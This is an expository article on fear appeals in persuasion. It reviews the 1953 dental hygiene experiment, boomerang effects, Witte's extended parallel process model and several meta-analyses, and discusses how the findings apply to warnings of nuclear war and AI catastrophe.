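# Fear appeals, reactance and boomerang effects in warnings of catastrophe

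## What fear appeals are and how they can fail

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to frighten people into accepting a recommendation. Health agencies use fear appeals against smoking and drunk driving, and insurers have used them to sell policies. Psychologists began to study fear appeals systematically in the early 1950s, and most of their research has concerned health. Warnings of catastrophe use the same technique, but the health research only partly explains how people respond to them. People who hear that a nuclear war or an advanced AI system could kill everyone may act on the warning, but they may also avoid the subject, give up, or become hostile to the speaker.

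Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, reduces a fear appeal to the argument that X is something to fear, so we should do Y to prevent X. The threat (X), the recommended action (Y) and the messenger can each fail separately.

Perceived threat combines how severe a person thinks a danger is with how likely they think it is to affect them. Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* illustrates this with a warning about icy pavements on university campuses. Students in Florida and Alaska may both accept that falls on ice kill people, but only those in Alaska expect to encounter ice. Whether students take the recommended action, wearing ice cleats, depends on two further beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that cleats would prevent a fall, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can find, afford and use them.

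The effect of a fear appeal also depends on the remedy it offers and on who delivers it. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, gave 1,204 schoolchildren different versions of a talk about roundworms and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted the drug when the talk described the loss as larger or more likely, or the drug as more effective. Hewgill and Miller (1965), in *Source Credibility and Response to Fear-Arousing Communications*, found that a highly credible speaker changed more attitudes with a strong fear appeal than with a weak one. A speaker with low credibility gained nothing from the stronger appeal, although a fault in that part of the experiment may explain the result.

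A message designed to frighten people may not frighten them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of 248 samples. Only 71 of these included a direct measure of fear. In the rest, researchers varied how much fear the message depicted and inferred how much people felt.

### The dental hygiene experiment of 1953

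The modern argument over fear appeals began with an experiment on dental hygiene. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture, all with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on cleaning teeth. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned unpleasant consequences. The same speaker recorded all three versions, and each had its own slides.

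The subjects were 200 high-school students in Connecticut, split into three lecture groups and a control group. A week before the lecture, they filled in what looked like a general health survey, with the dental questions scattered among the others. They answered a second questionnaire right after the lecture and a third a week later.

The strong lecture stirred up emotion, and it taught the facts as well as the other two did. Students who heard it rated it as more interesting and of higher quality, but they also disliked it more and complained more about its content. Students who heard the minimal lecture conformed most to the advice, while the strong lecture produced no change in dental habits larger than chance could explain. A week after the lecture, the experimenters exposed the students to counterpropaganda, and the minimal group resisted it best.

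Janis and Feshbach explained this by tension left over from the lecture. Advice on brushing is supposed to reassure the listener, but after a strong enough scare it may not reassure enough, which gives the listener a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. They considered three forms this defence might take. In inattention, the frightened listener stops taking in the message. In aggression, the listener turns against the communicator and rejects the arguments too. In defensive avoidance, which comes after exposure, the listener forgets what the lecture contained, loses interest in the subject or minimises the danger. *Unintended Effects of Fear Appeals* (Cho, 1999) reports that the results supported only avoidance, and only indirectly, because the experimenters relied on questionnaires and could not observe the avoidance itself.

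The strong lecture failed to improve students' dental habits, but it did not leave them with worse habits than the control group. The experiment therefore does not prove that fear backfires, though people often cite it as proof. The lecture may have failed simply because students did not believe it, which has little to do with fear. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, points out that high-school students know neglected teeth rarely lead to the horrors on the slides.

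Other researchers replicated the result several times, according to Stuteville, although one team could not arouse different degrees of fear about dental hygiene in Air Force recruits. Other studies found the reverse. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get a free tetanus shot with a high-fear message than with a more moderate one, and Chester Insko and his colleagues found high fear better at convincing seventh graders never to smoke. By 1984, when Boster and Mongeau reviewed the research in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, some experiments had shown compliance rising with fear and others had shown it falling. The disagreement has continued. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective.

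Stuteville reconciled the early results by arguing that fear works when people have only a weak tie to the dangerous behaviour, or when a single act removes the danger. After two women died from a can of spoiled tuna in the early 1960s, tuna sales collapsed almost immediately, because shoppers could easily buy something else. Smokers faced a much larger risk, but they had a habit to break and no harmless cigarette to switch to, and most kept smoking.

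### Measuring an effect

Researchers measure persuasion at three levels. Attitude is how favourably a person judges an action, intention is whether they plan to take it, and behaviour is whether they do. The levels are related but not interchangeable. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the articles measured behaviour. Evidence that fear appeals work therefore very often comes from questionnaires that people completed shortly after reading an alarming message.

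A control group shows what would have happened without the message. Stuteville mentions groups that put up crosses where drivers had died, after which accidents increased at the same spots. The crosses may have caused the increase, but traffic may also have been growing everywhere, and only a comparison with similar stretches of road without crosses could show whether the crosses were responsible. Some studies compare a frightening message with no message, and others compare it with a milder version. The second design can show whether a warning should be more or less frightening, but not whether to issue one at all. Simpson adds that neither design tests fear against a different method of persuasion, such as building people's confidence that they can change.

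To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert their results to an effect size. The commonest one, d, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of the message group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

Suppose smokers rate their intention to quit from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20. If smokers who saw a frightening advertisement average 56, then d = 6/20 = 0.30. If they average 44, then d = −0.30, and the advertisement has lowered their intention to quit.

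The positive figure is close to the average d of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found across all their studies, using an index that combined attitudes, intentions and behaviours. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that a random person from the message group outscores a random person from the control group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. So the typical fear appeal has a small average effect, and many people do not change.

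An experiment with 50 people in each group would often miss a true effect of 0.29, because the margin of error around d is about 0.4 in either direction. The 1953 experiment had 200 students in four groups, or about 50 in each if the groups were equal, so it could have missed a small benefit or a small harm from the strong lecture.

### Four outcomes that people call "backfire"

"Backfire" covers at least four different outcomes, and a warning can produce more than one of them at once.

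The mildest failure is a null effect, in which the fear appeal produces no detectable change. In the only behavioural study in the vaccination review, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and detected no difference in the share of each group that went on to get vaccinated.

A boomerang effect is a change in the direction opposite to the one the message intended, measured against people who did not receive it. Byrne and Hart (2009), in a chapter of *Communication Yearbook 33*, also accept a change within one person from before the message to after it, though that looser test has the same weakness as the roadside crosses example. Cho cites a 1974 study in which people who had taken a drug education programme bought more marijuana and LSD than people who had not. Other boomerangs appear only in beliefs or attitudes, not in behaviour. In Zhao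 and Fink's *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, a study of 458 people, a message that agreed with what people already thought persuaded them, and a message that contradicted it pushed them further away. The researchers attributed the boomerang to reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is being taken away. These studies don't establish how common boomerangs are.

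Fear appeals can also have unwanted side effects, which are harms other than a reversal of the intended change. For warnings of catastrophe, the most important is despair. Cho showed 274 college students messages about skin cancer and followed up four weeks later. Students who had never intended to protect themselves, the group a campaign would most want to reach, reported more fatalism, hopelessness and avoidance of the subject than students who already took precautions or planned to. Fatalism here means believing that a danger is real and that nothing can prevent it. Cho noted that nobody had yet established whether such reactions lead to boomerangs in behaviour, since a person who feels hopeless after a warning can still take precautions.

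Fear appeals can also have side effects on people outside the audience. Cho discusses a seat-belt slogan that invited anyone who found a belt confining to think about a wheelchair. The slogan may have got people to buckle up, but it also presented disability as something to dread. *Health Campaigns* summarises a typology in which the boomerang is one of at least 11 kinds of unintended effect.

A warning can also make people trust the speaker less. Byrne and Hart describe advertising research in which viewers who sensed an attempt to manipulate their emotions were more likely to think badly of both the advertisement and its sponsor. Cho's list of recorded reactions to fear appeals includes the same suspicion, that the communicator is deliberately trying to scare people. Dislike of a message is weaker evidence of lost trust, since the students of 1953 complained about the strong lecture and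 still rated it highly. A loss of trust may not show up in the measured attitude at all, because listeners can accept that a danger is real but resent the person who told them and discount whatever that person says next. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to give more than one warning.

### Individual and collective remedies

In each of these experiments, a person could carry out the remedy and benefit from it whatever anybody else did. Smokers could stop smoking, the Connecticut students could brush their teeth properly, and the children in Chu's study could take a drug that killed their worms.

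No individual can prevent a nuclear war. A citizen can vote, donate, march or write to a legislator, but whether any of this reduces the danger depends on millions of other people and especially on a few governments. The same is true of warnings about AI, where companies and states make most of the decisions. In such cases, the important belief is collective efficacy, which means believing that a group, such as a movement or a country, can reduce the danger by acting together. Health experiments have rarely needed to measure it.

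Signing a petition, like getting a tetanus shot, is a single easy act, so self-efficacy is high. But the shot protects the person who gets it, while one signature changes the risk of war too little to notice. The extended parallel process model, which Worthington describes as the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today, predicts that people will reject a frightening message if they doubt either that they can act or that acting will help.

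Avoidance also affects people differently when the threat is nuclear war. A smoker who puts lung cancer out of mind goes on smoking and bears the consequences, but somebody who puts nuclear war out of mind feels better and faces almost exactly the same personal risk as before. The harm is to the collective effort, which loses a supporter. It is hard to call this a mistake in the way that the smoker's denial is, and telling the person more about blast and radiation doesn't change what they personally gain or lose by avoiding the subject.

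Fear of a collective danger can also produce action that leaves the danger in place. Stuteville notes that Americans bought a sizable number of expensive fallout shelters during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and almost none afterwards. By the usual standards of a health campaign, the buyers responded well, because they took the threat seriously and acted on it. Their shelters might have protected their families but did nothing to make war less likely. A study that measured only whether frightened people acted would score them the same as people who had joined a campaign for arms control.

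## How threat and efficacy decide the response to a frightening message

The extended parallel process model is meant to explain why the same warning leads some people to protect themselves and others to reject it. Witte (1992) proposed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, arguing that existing theories could explain experiments in which persuasion rose steadily with threat, but not those in which it rose and then fell, or in which stronger threats reduced it.

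### Two appraisals and three responses

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two appraisals. People first appraise the threat, judging how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and don't respond to the warning. If it seems serious, they become afraid, which motivates them to judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When the message offers no remedy, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

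People who think they can avert the danger go into danger control, in which they think about the hazard, plan, and change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People who think they cannot avert it go into fear control, in which they manage their fear without reducing the danger. They may refuse to think about the subject, call the message exaggerated, or decide that the sender is trying to manipulate them. Witte holds that fear control interferes with danger control, because a man who denies that AIDS concerns him does not ask his partner to use a condom.

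In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly a person responds, and perceived efficacy determines the kind of response. A more frightening message can therefore have different effects, because it strengthens whichever response the person's beliefs about the remedy have started.

People who see little threat at the first appraisal may not act even when the remedy is easy, as happened with radon. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test their homes for this radioactive gas, which seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. Testing was simple and cheap, but few people responded. Witte cites Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, who reported that people believed their own radon levels were lower than average and underestimated how harmful the gas was. Those who suspected a serious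 problem in their own home were more inclined to test, though testing was no easier for them.

### What Witte took from earlier theories

Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley set out the drive model in 1953. It rests on an idea that Janis and Feshbach also used to explain their dental lecture, that if the advice does not reassure people, they will find another way to relieve their fear. If the model is right, a moderate scare should persuade better than a mild or severe one. Witte kept the idea that fear itself can cause people to reject a message.

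Howard Leventhal argued in 1970 that people respond to the danger and to their fear in two parallel processes, the source of the terms danger control and fear control. This explained how someone could be terrified and still behave sensibly. Leventhal did not specify precisely when one process would prevail, and Witte's comparison of threat with efficacy was meant to supply that rule.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975, explained people's responses to frightening messages by their beliefs rather than their emotions. Rogers introduced severity, susceptibility and response efficacy, and later self-efficacy, and Witte adopted all four. The two theories agree that people accept a message most readily when threat and efficacy are both high. They differ about people who feel threatened but see no way to protect themselves. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance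 With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, a review of fear appeal research, explains that Witte's model includes a second, defensive kind of motivation, which leads people to reject the message.

The theories also differ in how they combine threat and efficacy. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) contrasts Witte's balance of threat against efficacy with the view that the beliefs multiply, so that there is no motivation if any one of them is zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader rates the remedy's efficacy 6 out of 10, and a warning raises the perceived threat from 4 to 8 on the same scale. If the two multiply, the motivation to act doubles, from 24 to 48. If the reader weighs one against the other, efficacy minus threat falls from +2 to −2, and the warning tips the reader into fear control. An experiment could tell the theories apart by holding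 efficacy at a middling level and raising the threat in several steps. Most fear appeal experiments compare only two levels of threat, too few to show a response that rises and then falls.

### Scoring an audience

Witte wanted campaigners to find out, before they wrote anything, whether their audience was already in danger control or fear control. To do this, they ask people to rate statements about the threat and the remedy, add up the ratings for each, and subtract the threat total from the efficacy total. A positive score predicts danger control and a negative score predicts fear control. For example, a University of Dundee questionnaire on skin cancer asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that they might develop the disease and that they are able to use sunscreen.

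The ratings below are invented. Two households have received a leaflet urging them to test for radon. A third person has read a leaflet that describes a nuclear war and asks readers to write to their legislator in favour of arms control. Each belief is measured by two statements, rated from 1 to 7.

| Belief | Worried household (radon) | Unworried household (radon) | Reader of nuclear war leaflet |
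|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 6 |
| Severity | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| **Threat total** | 21 | 9 | 24 |
| Response efficacy | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Self-efficacy | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |
| **Efficacy total** | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| **Score (efficacy − threat)** | +4 | +16 | −7 |

The worried household scores +4 and can be expected to order a test kit. The nuclear reader scores −7 and can be expected to put the leaflet away and try to think about something else. According to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, campaigners can tell people with positive scores more about the danger, as long as the message also covers the remedy. People with negative scores are already too scared and should hear only about the remedy. For the nuclear leaflet, that would mean cutting the description of firestorms and using the space to show that letters from citizens have changed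 policy.

The unworried household has the highest score of the three, +16, but will probably do nothing. Like the real households of 1988, it rates the remedy highly and the threat low. The subtraction leaves out the first appraisal, of whether the threat is serious, so a campaigner has to check the threat total separately to avoid mistaking indifference for danger control.

### Where the tipping point lies

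Witte's "critical point" is the point at which perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, so they accept the message more readily as the threat grows. People with low efficacy reach it at once. People with moderate efficacy accept the message up to a moderate level of threat, after which the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they stop trying to control it.

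Witte does not say in advance where the tipping point lies, and expects it to vary with the topic, the population and the individual. The score puts it at zero, which is meaningful only if a step on the threat scale weighs as much as a step on the efficacy scale. Strong agreement that radon is deadly may not exactly offset strong agreement that a test kit is easy to use.

Witte's formula deals with this by standardizing the ratings first, expressing each as its distance from the sample's average in standard deviations. (Witte's worked examples use raw totals, as the table does.) But standardizing can reverse the prediction for the same reader. Suppose the nuclear reader belongs to a sample that averages 24 on threat and 12 on efficacy, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The reader's threat rating is exactly average, and the efficacy rating is 1.25 standard deviations above average. The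 standardized score is therefore +1.25, which predicts danger control, while the raw score of −7 predicted fear control.

Since standardized scores average zero in any sample, some people will nearly always fall on each side of zero, however frightened or calm the group is. Participants in Witte's two pilot studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. The standardized score can identify who feels more threatened than confident compared with others in the group, but not whether the group as a whole has passed the tipping point, which a campaigner would most like to know.

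The pilot studies gave the formula modest support. In one study 40 students, and in the other 146, read a message about AIDS and condoms and answered questions about both. In both studies, students with positive scores had clearly better attitudes to condoms than the others, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their intentions to use them. When 115 students from the larger study came back six weeks later, the groups did not differ reliably in what they had done. Most of the differences in defensive reactions were in the predicted direction, but most were too small to rule out chance. Witte presented the results as preliminary.

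Even the difference in attitudes is partly circular, because the larger study's attitude scale included "effective/not effective" and its efficacy questions were about whether condoms prevent AIDS. Students who thought condoms worked would have scored higher on both.

Nearly all the students in Witte's study rated AIDS as extremely serious, whichever message they had read, so the severity ratings hardly varied. Witte got around this by asking them to rank dying of AIDS against deaths such as drowning, burning and burial alive. Nearly everyone would probably rate human extinction as extremely serious too, so differences in perceived threat would come almost entirely from how likely people think it is.

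### Whether fear does the work

Rogers had explained persuasion by beliefs, and Witte brought fear back into the explanation. In Witte's account, perceived threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear leads them to reject it. This is hard to test because people who see a greater threat also tend to be more afraid, so when a message raises both, researchers cannot tell which one changed the reader's mind. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that perceived threat predicted fear, which is consistent with Witte's model.

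Some results count against Witte's account of fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a study of cigarette warning labels by Owusu, So and Popova, in which people who responded constructively reported more negative emotion than people who responded defensively. If fear caused rejection, the defensive group should have reported more. Witte also proposed that high efficacy keeps fear down. According to *When Cigarette Smoking Meets COVID-19*, researchers have rarely tested this, and their results conflict. One study found less fear among people with high efficacy, and another found more fear among people who believed in the remedy.

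Some psychologists also doubt that emotions in general cause behaviour directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of driving research, quotes Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argue that knowing somebody is afraid does not tell you whether they will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run. On this view, fear may direct attention to a problem, while beliefs about the remedy decide what people do next. Pooled studies of fear appeals also find that response efficacy predicts intentions better than fear does. Fear may still matter, but a campaigner could use most of Witte's advice without knowing whether fear changes behaviour directly.

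### What could prove the model wrong

A theory that allows for acceptance, rejection and indifference can explain almost any result. If a stronger warning persuades more people, the theory implies that the audience had not reached the tipping point, and if it persuades fewer, that the audience had passed it. *Managing Fear* explains that people who did not change include both those who never reacted and those who were controlling their fear, so counting behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. Defensive avoidance is also difficult to ask about because, as Witte remarks, people who are avoiding a threat won't know it.

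In the pilot studies, students with positive scores dismissed the AIDS message as exaggerated or boring slightly more than students with negative scores, the opposite of the prediction. After seeing this result, Witte suggested that people who already protect themselves may see no need for another warning. That is plausible, but if dismissing a message can be a sign of either process, researchers cannot use it to tell which one is occurring.

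The model makes a testable prediction that people who feel highly threatened and doubt the remedy will reject the message. Fehrenbach (2015), in *Designing Messages to Reduce Meat Consumption*, tested a similar prediction with 373 Americans who ate meat about once a day. Some watched a video that paired a serious health threat with strong encouragement about eating less meat, others watched a version with the threat and little encouragement, and a control group watched neither. Both videos persuaded people about equally well. The viewers who got little encouragement were no more likely to feel manipulated, disparage the message or avoid the subject. These results fit better with an additive model, in which threat persuades people even without efficacy.

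A defender of Witte could reply that the viewers already believed they could eat less meat, and that people rely on such beliefs when a message gives no efficacy information. The reply is fair for one experiment. But it also implies that leaving encouragement out of a message never tests the model properly, and that researchers must find people whose efficacy really is low. Only 153 of Fehrenbach's participants took part in the follow-up a week later, so the evidence on lasting behaviour is more limited.

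Critics of the model's 12 formal propositions found that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them and that none had unequivocal support. Good tests are scarce. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* counts as few as six studies in nearly 70 years that varied threat and efficacy independently, randomly assigned people to conditions and measured behaviour. Radboud University's *A multilab replication of Witte* is a project to repeat, in several laboratories, the 1994 experiment that researchers generally treat as the model's founding test.

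The kind of threat may matter too. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* compares Witte's model with the terror management health model, which holds that threats of death trigger unconscious responses as well as conscious ones. Ratings of threat and efficacy capture only conscious beliefs, so if this is right, they would miss part of the response to warnings of nuclear war or extinction.

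### Measuring the defences directly

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a 2021 experiment that measured fear control directly instead of inferring it from a failure to act. The researchers used an online Red Cross course on chronic diseases such as cancer and diabetes. They recruited people in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit, and analysed 230 of them. One group saw only videos about the danger. A second saw the same videos followed by practical advice, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables or do a squat. A third saw the advice first, then the videos about the danger.

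Afterwards, participants rated threat, efficacy and their intention to change, and answered questions about three defences: suppression (not wanting to think about the diseases), reappraisal (looking for reasons to worry less, such as that doctors would find a cure) and denial (believing the information was exaggerated). The researchers left out avoidance because they thought it too hard to measure in an online survey.

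Neither the added advice nor the order had a detectable effect on efficacy, threat, defences or intentions. Because the advice did not detectably raise efficacy, the experiment could not show what happens when a message does. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

The ratings are still useful for comparing individuals. People with higher efficacy intended more strongly to change, and they suppressed and reappraised less, as Witte would expect. But they also denied more, which contradicts the model. Suppression was the only defence associated with weaker intentions to change. Poor measurement may explain some of this, since answers to the denial questions were not closely correlated and the researchers dropped one of the three questions. The results are also only correlational, so people who already intended to change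 may have felt less need to avoid thinking about the subject. If the pattern is real, not every defence is a refusal to act, because a person can call a warning exaggerated and still follow its advice.

### Collective efficacy

Witte groups nuclear weapons fallout, radioactive waste and reactor accidents as hazards that people dread and feel unable to do anything about. The model predicts fear control for all of them. In Witte's example, people who live next door to a reactor may deny that an accident could happen, ignore the plant, or join angry protests. Witte counts the protests as reactance and therefore as fear control.

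That classification works poorly when the remedy is political. Anger at a leaflet about condoms does nothing to prevent AIDS, but protest is one of the few ways neighbours can get a reactor closed or made safer. Witte quotes a grassroots activist who joined a campaign for the sake of her children and stayed because she got so angry, and treats this as an example of lashing out. It could equally be an example of danger control, since the activist was still campaigning. For collective threats, researchers would have to judge an angry response by whether it targets the source of the danger rather than by its tone.

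The efficacy part of the score also needs changing. The invented nuclear reader was confident about writing a letter, with ratings of 7 and 6, but scored badly because one letter seemed unlikely to prevent a war. That belief is reasonable, and telling the reader how easy it is to write would not change it. A better questionnaire would also measure collective efficacy, for example by asking whether governments would cut their arsenals if enough citizens demanded it, and whether enough citizens will demand it.

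Suppose the reader answers 5 and 4. How to add these ratings is not obvious, and the choice changes the prediction:

- If the new ratings simply join the efficacy total, it rises from 17 to 26, the score becomes +2, and the model predicts danger control. But this happens largely because efficacy now has six statements and threat only four.
- If each total becomes an average, efficacy is 4.3 and threat is 6, so the reader remains in fear control.
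- If the collective ratings replace the two ratings of response efficacy, the efficacy total is 22 and the score is −2, which is close to the tipping point but still on the side of fear control.

Replacing response efficacy with collective efficacy seems the most defensible choice, because a collective remedy depends on whether the group's action would work. This change still leaves out the individual's reason for joining. In the health experiments, believing more strongly in the remedy always gives a person more reason to use it. But people may join a movement they think is on the edge of success, because they feel their own contribution counts, and stay out of one they are certain will succeed without them. Action could therefore rise with collective efficacy and then fall, which a single subtraction cannot represent. An experiment would need to vary threat and collective efficacy independently,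 and to record public acts such as joining or donating as well as private defences.

A survey that Witte cites suggests that people want this kind of information. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure their citizens that local reactors were safe. Near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risks of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and 43% about measures to prevent accidents and the consequences of exposure. Witte takes this as a demand for efficacy. Governments and plant operators would have to do much of what these people asked about, so the demand was for collective efficacy.

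Witte recommends involving the public in decisions and keeping people informed, because both make them feel more in control. That feeling is worth less when the danger depends on other governments or on companies, since people can feel well informed about a risk that nobody is reducing. Witte also insists that communicators not persuade an audience that a hazard is safe when it is not, or when nobody knows. The same rule should apply to claims about remedies. An organisation that warns of nuclear war can truthfully tell readers that public pressure may affect arms policy, but it would mislead them if it raised their sense of efficacy by promising that their letters will prevent a war.

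## What the meta-analyses of fear appeals found

Individual experiments on fear appeals are small and often contradict each other, so psychologists have tested Witte's model largely by pooling them. Witte and Mike Allen published a meta-analysis in 2000, as did de Hoog and colleagues in 2007. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only the few experiments that could test the model strictly, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled almost every experiment they could find. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective.

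| Meta-analysis | Experiments pooled | Outcome | Result (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen (2000) | 8 to 24 for each result | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, separately | Adding efficacy statements: 0.23 to 0.35 |
| de Hoog and colleagues (2007) | 105 | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, separately | Extra effect of combining threat with response efficacy: 0.09 to 0.14, not distinguishable from zero |
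| Peters and colleagues | 6 | Behaviour only | Threat: 0.31 when efficacy is high, no detectable effect when it is low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples from 127 articles | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | Fear appeal: 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons from 84 papers | Intentions and behaviour, averaged | Fear appeal: 0.35 with a statement that the remedy works, 0.18 without |

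The main disagreement is over what a frightening message does to people who doubt that they can avert the danger.

### The meta-analyses of 2000 and 2007

Witte and Allen found that both kinds of efficacy information were associated with slightly more persuasion. In Bigsby and Albarracín's conversion of their figures, telling people that the remedy works had effects of 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour, and telling people that they can carry it out had effects of 0.35 and 0.25. Witte and Allen then sorted messages into four groups, by high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Messages high in both changed behaviour most, as the model predicts. But Witte and Allen counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of information, so this comparison could not separate the effects of the two.

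De Hoog and colleagues tested a different idea, that a danger's apparent severity shapes people's attitudes while feeling personally vulnerable gets them to act. Their 105 studies broadly supported it. Feeling vulnerable predicted intentions and behaviour but had no link with attitudes. The team also checked whether threat and response efficacy reinforce each other, as they should under Witte's model, and found only the small and unreliable effects in the table. This is weak evidence against the model, because few of the studies dealt with response efficacy. Only 12 could be used to estimate its effect on intentions, and six its effect on behaviour.

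### Six experiments on behaviour

Peters and colleagues blamed the long disagreement on flawed methods. Witte's model predicts that the effect of threat depends on the level of efficacy, and an experiment that varies only the threat cannot detect this interaction. The team therefore went back through the publications in earlier meta-analyses, added some more, and kept only experiments that created all four combinations of high and low threat with high and low efficacy and recorded what people did. Six experiments qualified.

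In these six, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies confirm that the campaign raises efficacy.

These two figures also limit what can have happened in the other two comparisons. Set the group with low threat and low efficacy at zero, and suppose that efficacy information on its own raises behaviour by some amount e:

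| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 0 | e |
| High threat | e − 0.40 | e + 0.31 |

If efficacy information alone had no effect (e = 0), then threat alone lowered behaviour by 0.40, a substantial boomerang. If threat alone had no effect, then efficacy information alone raised behaviour by 0.40. These figures are approximate, because effect sizes pooled from different studies do not add up exactly. The true effects could lie anywhere between these two cases, and six experiments are too few to locate them. This uncertainty hardly matters to a campaigner, because threat does not help people who doubt the remedy anywhere in that range, and it may well harm them.

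### The largest pool of experiments

Tannenbaum and colleagues set looser rules. An experiment needed a group that saw a frightening message, a comparison group that saw a milder message or none, and a measure of attitudes, intentions or behaviour, but it did not need to vary efficacy. Where an experiment had several groups, they compared the most frightening message with the least frightening condition. They screened 430 reports, and 127 qualified. They also wrote to request necessary statistics missing from 39 articles, and got usable data for three.

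They used this pool to test two claims about efficacy statements, which tell people that the remedy works, that they can manage it, or both. Some researchers hold that a fear appeal without such a statement will backfire, and others only that it will work less well. Fear appeals that coders marked as having an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43. Those without one still had an effect of 0.21, with a confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true average) from 0.13 to 0.29. This supports the milder claim and contradicts the claim that they backfire.

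Tannenbaum and colleagues then divided the samples by topic, type of audience and type of behaviour, among other things. They found no category in which fear appeals reliably did worse than the comparison. The lowest average was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. That average came from only 18 samples, and its confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18.

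Their data also bear on the tipping point. In 21 samples, researchers had used at least three levels of threat, and the most frightening message did no better or worse than the moderate one (d = −0.05), although the estimate is imprecise. If a tipping point were common at these levels of fear, the strongest messages should have done worse. Averages can also hide a tipping point that differs from person to person. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer work by Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen that tracks fear within the same individual and finds that persuasion rises and then falls.

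"No identified circumstances" of backfire, as Tannenbaum and colleagues put it, is a statement about averages. They calculated that about 85% of the variation among their results reflected real differences between studies and could not be put down to chance. Together with the confidence interval around the average, that implies that true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.45 around a mean of 0.29. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero. The estimate is rough, and some of the variation surely comes from poor measurement, but an average above zero in every category is compatible with a good many individual messages that backfired. (Bigsby and Albarracín give a much lower figure for real variation, 23%. They seem to have taken it from a model that already allows for such variation, which would make it too low.)

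### Why the two results seem to conflict

The 2013 and 2015 meta-analyses seem to conflict partly because they address different questions. Peters and colleagues found no detectable effect of threat when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions that make the effect negative, and found none. Both are correct if frightening people who doubt the remedy has no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the 2013 paper among those that found negative effects, but its main result for low efficacy was no effect.

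There is still a gap between no detectable effect and 0.21. Probably the most important reason is that an audience can have high perceived efficacy even when the message contains no efficacy statement. Most people already believe that a vaccine protects them and that they are capable of getting one. If a leaflet about tetanus leaves this out, its readers rely on what they already believe, as Witte's model allows. Tannenbaum and colleagues coded message content and had no measure of what the audience believed, so many of their 154 samples without efficacy statements probably consisted of people who had no doubts about the remedy.

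Experiments that cross threat with efficacy, by contrast, often try to create doubt. Smerecnik and Ruiter told some readers that condoms prevent HIV infection and others that a person can be infected even while using one. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the frightening message's effect as 0.76 on the first group and −0.19 on the second. In a similar experiment by Smalec and Klingle on seeking help for bulimia, the frightening message worked very well (1.40) when it came with the assurance that asking for help would be easy, and had the opposite effect (−0.60) when it came with the remark that asking would probably be difficult.

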